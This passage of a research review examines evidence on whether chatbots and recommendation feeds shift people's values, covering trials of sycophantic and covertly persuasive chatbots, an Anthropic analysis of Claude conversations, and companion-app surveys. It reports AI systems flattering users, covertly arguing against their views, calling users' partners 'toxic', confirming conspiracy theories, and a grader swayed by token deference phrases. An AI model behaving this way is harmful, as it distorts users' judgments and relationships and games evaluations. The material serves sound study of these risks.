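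However, people learned how supportive a short conversation felt, which is a poor guide to whether confiding in a machine will be good for them over several years. Their rising opinion of AI also doesn't by itself explain why fewer people chose a human in the month-long trial, since they could choose both. A person might sensibly decide that the AI is enough for most troubles, or might get out of the habit of calling a friend. The trial's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants weren't asked about meta-preferences, such as whether they wanted to become people who confide in machines.

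### Advice that takes the user's side

Evidence about moral conduct bears more directly on values. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

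The researchers then tested how such advice affects people. They asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. They had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than the other group did, and half a point (10%) less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing something about themselves. The effects were larger, at 62% and 28%, in a companion experiment in which 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single AI response.

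No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the experiment only compares a flattering chatbot with a critical one. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot talking people into feeling guilty. An apology is also not always the right response. In the companion experiment, Reddit readers had judged the person to be at fault, but the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts for the live experiment, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

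Cheng and colleagues measured how people applied their values to a particular case. A man may refuse to apologise to his sister because only his values have changed and he no longer cares about her feelings, or because only his beliefs have changed and he now thinks he did nothing to hurt them. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the critical one did, which fits a change in beliefs better. One such conversation may do little harm. If the man had one after every quarrel for ten years, his concern for other people would probably change too, but this is a conjecture that an eight-round conversation can't test.

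Participants who used the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again than the other group was with theirs. The two groups called their chatbots objective about equally often. The researchers told everyone which version they had used only after collecting the ratings, so the experiment does not show whether people would have stood by their judgment once they knew.

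### Social media feeds

Recommendation feeds have optimised what people see for much longer than chatbots have. In 2023 the platform X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that selected and reordered posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, without X's involvement.

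Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed people's political opinions. Users who switched scored 4.7 percentage points higher on a measure of sharing Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and far more popular ones. But the switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or how satisfied they were with life. The changes in opinion, including the change in priorities, need not reflect a change in values. Somebody who reads about crime every morning may rank it as a higher priority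 without caring more about safety.

Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people keep following those accounts after the algorithm is turned off. No participant started using the algorithm and then stopped during the study, so the researchers inferred this persistence by comparing different groups of users. People who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may also be unusually responsive to a change of feed.

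If the explanation is right, it affects how to interpret earlier null results. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election took the algorithmic feed away from users and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. That result shows little about how years with the algorithm had already affected them. Similarly, a study that took chatbots away from long-term users and found them unchanged would show little about whether the chatbots had already influenced them.

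Feeds can also affect feelings about political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how warmly users felt towards their own side compared with the other. The researchers chose the posts for their hostility, so the result shows that a feed could have this effect, but not whether X's own feed did.

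It is unclear whether the rightward tilt was intentional. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when the experiment began, but earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. The tilt could plausibly be a side effect of pursuing engagement.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence against alarm comes from a test of deliberate persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument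 moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

If a chatbot built to change an opinion barely changes it in eight weeks, an accidental slant on the same subject probably won't change it much either. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely exaggerate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people to have openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world.

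But the covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, whereas people in Shi's personal group talked about personal matters every day. It was also arguing against a view that people already held. And many users will choose to have open conversations because they want help with a hard question. Dai's worry about persuasive but mistaken moral arguments is about these users, and the 21-point figure is more relevant to them than the 1-point figure.

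Influence can be much stronger when people have no firm view and rely on the AI to help them form one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, where two choices were both defensible, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this, and they followed the agent 86% of the time. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, while only 15% mentioned the agent. The study tested professional judgment about data, not moral judgment. But the result is a problem for any test of corruption that asks people whether they endorse how they came to a view, because most of these specialists left the AI out when they explained their choices.

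### Longer periods, whole societies and stronger AI

None of these trials lasted longer than about eight weeks, and people form values over years. There is some evidence that changes in opinion can outlast a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a follow-up in which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political opinions remained a month later. Extrapolating any of these trends in a straight line would be a mistake, though. In the companionship trial, the appeal of a warm chatbot faded within weeks while the demand for one grew, and neither trend could continue at that rate for long.

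Randomised trials are also poorly suited to detecting a change that affects everybody, because they measure the difference between two groups, and a change common to both cancels out. Suppose AI companions gradually lower people's expectations of friends, even among people who don't use the companions. Expectations would be equally low in both groups, so researchers would find no effect. Or suppose a woman is in the group without an AI companion, but her friends have started telling their troubles to ChatGPT and call her less often. AI has changed her life, but researchers would count her as unexposed to it.

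Finally, the month-long chatbot trials used models that were already behind the best available, and AI systems have become more persuasive since. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems reliably beat championship debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds in conversation. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Their advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

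Being better at winning arguments does not make a system better at changing values. In the companionship trial, the strongest setting worked less well than a moderate one, but each person stayed on one setting for the whole month. A more capable system could learn how much warmth each user responds to and adjust it as the user tires of it.

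## Studies of real conversations and long-term companion users

In the trials described above, researchers chose the chatbot and often the topic. Studies of people who already use chatbots for their own reasons can cover many more people, or longer periods, but they are worse at showing what caused what.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Because it examined values and not just preferences, it comes closer to Dai's worry than most of the experiments do.

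### Three kinds of distortion

The paper's example is a woman deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by persuading her that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Even if she has the facts right, it could distort her value judgment by pressing her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or it could distort only her action, if she understands the forest and wants to protect it but is short of time and asks the chatbot to write her public comment, which fails to express her position.

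A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this to the potential doctors have to distort a patient's choices, because they control her prescriptions and much of what she understands about her health, though most doctors don't. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as regret or an action the user took because of a false belief.

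A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Someone who regularly asks the chatbot whether they are a good person would count as moderate for value judgments, and someone who says they trust only its ethical guidance would count as severe. In a test, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human grader's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that graded every moderate case as severe would still meet it.

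### What the conversations contained

| What the chatbot might distort | Severe potential | Actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

In 1.5 million conversations, these rates amount to about 700 cases of actually distorted beliefs and 270 of actually distorted actions. The potential for distortion was much more common when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

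In conversations where users' value judgments were at risk, people had usually asked Claude to judge someone they knew. It called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", assigned blame in percentages and told them to leave. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it. Claude was doing what its users wanted and nobody intended harm, as in the situation Dai described.

The cases of distorted action mostly involved personal messages. People sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". The people with distorted beliefs had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret and still believed the theory.

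### Why finding no distorted value judgments means little

The researchers could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who realised a month later that Claude had talked them into a harsh view of their brother would have no reason to return to the conversation and say so. Beliefs are easier to check, because a grader can see that a user's neighbours are probably not running a surveillance operation, even if the user thinks they are. A grader has no comparable fact to check a moral judgment against, so the method relies on users expressing regret and misses the worst cases of value corruption, in which people see nothing to regret.

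There is also some sign that value judgments are actually distorted in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues separately analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They report the ratings for conversations with actual distortion of this kind, so the grader must have found some in that set.

Even a perfect grader would miss slow changes, because the study examined each conversation separately and asked whether a judgment fit the person's values. If the woman's concern for forests faded over 200 conversations, her support for the development would fit her new values, and the study would count it as authentic.

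### People who choose to defer

Sharma and colleagues believe that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI may disempower them if it substitutes its judgment for theirs, even with good intentions. But a Catholic who takes a moral question to a priest may believe that the Church judges better than she does, and deferring to it expresses her values.

The researchers allow for this, saying that deference is not disempowering in itself and that adults sometimes choose it. By their definition, a man who concludes that Claude judges his quarrels more fairly than he does can ask it for a verdict and still be entirely authentic. Yet if he does so every time, his case counts as severe on their scale. That is defensible in a measure of potential disempowerment, since he has given the chatbot a lot of power over him. But it means that the published rates include an unknown number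 of people who are deferring sensibly.

His choice to defer doesn't settle the matter either, because the chatbot may have led him to it, for instance by taking his side for a year. A single transcript can't show how he came to trust Claude. Authenticity also doesn't distinguish corruption from improvement, since a cruel man who acts on his values is authentic too.

### Do people reward it?

In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement because some simulated users rewarded it. Real users may do something similar. Among the rated Claude conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion and across all topics. The share was also above average when users' beliefs had actually been distorted. It was well below average when their value judgments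 or actions had actually been distorted, probably because the grader had often identified those cases by the user's regret.

These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. They may have liked Claude's warmth or detail rather than its readiness to judge. Still, a company that trained a model directly on such ratings would risk rewarding the distortion along with whatever people liked.

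Companies often train on a preference model instead, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they would prefer. To test whether such a model encourages answers that take over the user's judgment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into giving them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was used to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches. As the batches grew, answers that took over the user's judgment would have become more common if the model scored them higher than others, and rarer if it scored them lower, but their share hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, since users appeared to prefer such answers, but the preference model also did nothing to discourage them.

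### A rise during 2025

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, near the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, partly because it continued gradually over several months. More people were raising personal topics, but that can't fully explain the rise, since the rate also increased within those topics. People may have grown more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. They may also have stopped rating ordinary tasks as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, which would leave a larger share of ratings from users in difficulty.

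Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four authors worked there, including Mrinank Sharma, who did all the analysis. Outsiders can't check the rates because only the company has the conversations, although the researchers published their grading instructions. Any bias could run in either direction, since the findings are unflattering to Anthropic and the other two authors had helped write the argument about cultural drift discussed earlier. A bigger concern is that Opus 4.5 may miss the same errors as the Claude models it graded. If one of them gave a user a persuasive but mistaken moral argument, Opus 4.5 might well have missed the mistake too.

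### A year with Character.AI

Following the same people over time is the obvious way to look for slow changes. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform whose chatbots play fictional characters, friends, romantic partners and therapists. About a year later, 439 of them answered again.

The survey measured three aspects of people's involvement with chatbots:

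- intensity, which included daily hours and how sorry they would be to lose the chatbots
- use for companionship
- willingness to confide

The study measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support from others and belonging. The follow-up also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

People who were heavily involved at the start tended to still be heavily involved a year later. Those who were more involved at the follow-up spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt at the start. The pattern held for all three measures of involvement.

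The effect is small, however. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with 0.14 more in well-being. The link through human contact is therefore:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that reduced human contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being. Human contact explains only a little over a quarter of the estimated total association between intense use and well-being. The rest is an association of −0.06, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

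The survey also can't show that chatbots caused any of this, because people chose for themselves whether to use them. Someone who loses a job may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to chatbots more, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers also asked about time with others only at the follow-up, so they don't know whether anyone's human contact had fallen.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 63% of the original participants did not return, largely because they had left the website used to recruit them. Those who did return had started out less happy and less intensely involved with chatbots than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for dropout statistically, but the adjustment can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

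The survey is more informative about how chatbot use develops. Among the 331 returning participants who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots more intensely at the start also used them more for companionship later, even after controlling for whether companionship was their main reason at the start. Some people therefore seem to drift into companionship without seeking it, which fits the growing demand in the Kirk and Shi trials. But the increase excludes the 108 who had stopped using chatbots, many of whom had presumably lost interest.

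None of the questions measured whether people had come to value friendship less. Someone who no longer cares about seeing friends could report the same number of hours as someone who badly misses them.

### Company rules about users' judgment

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document describing how it wants its models to behave, around five values. It did so because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

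A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* gives the example of a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they would decide as a decision already made. The model should also be objective by default. Users may ask it to take a particular viewpoint, but it shouldn't guess which one they would like, as 林 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news site in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*.

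The email rule could have kept some Claude users from sending messages they regretted. Dai's difficulty remains, because a model that helps someone reflect still has to choose which considerations to raise. Rules that respect people's choices offer the least protection to those who want a chatbot to judge for them, as nearly all the users in Sharma's value-judgment cases did. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

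According to Mowshowitz, the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's document relies more on rules of action. Good character might help a model in cases that the rules don't cover, but outsiders can more easily check whether it has followed a rule.

Publishing such a document doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully meet the new Spec, as 林 also reported. Sharma's conversations took place before either document came out, so the figures can't show whether the documents work. The study's preference-model test is more relevant, since training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not teach that model to penalise answers that took over the user's judgment. Researchers could repeat the study on newer models, but they would need a better grader. When two answers gave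 identical advice, Opus 4.5 sometimes graded one of them better because it added a phrase such as "but you know best". A company could train a model to add that phrase without changing the model's influence on anyone.
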